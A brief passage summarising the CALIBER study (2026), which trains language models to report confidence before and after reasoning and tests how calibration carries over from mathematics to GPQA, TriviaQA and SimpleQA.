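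*CALIBER* (2026) trains models to give a confidence both before and after they reason. It used mathematics problems for training, then tested models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on graduate-level science questions (GPQA), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. On these new questions, the smaller model's confidence still rose after reasoning, by about 5 points on average, when its answer was right. Calibration on the new sets also improved, but visible errors remained, and *CALIBER* judges SimpleQA separately as a more extreme shift. Like Jin and colleagues' experiments, *CALIBER* compares ways of training a chat model. Measuring the extra error would also require the base models' results on the same mathematics problems and the same obscure questions.
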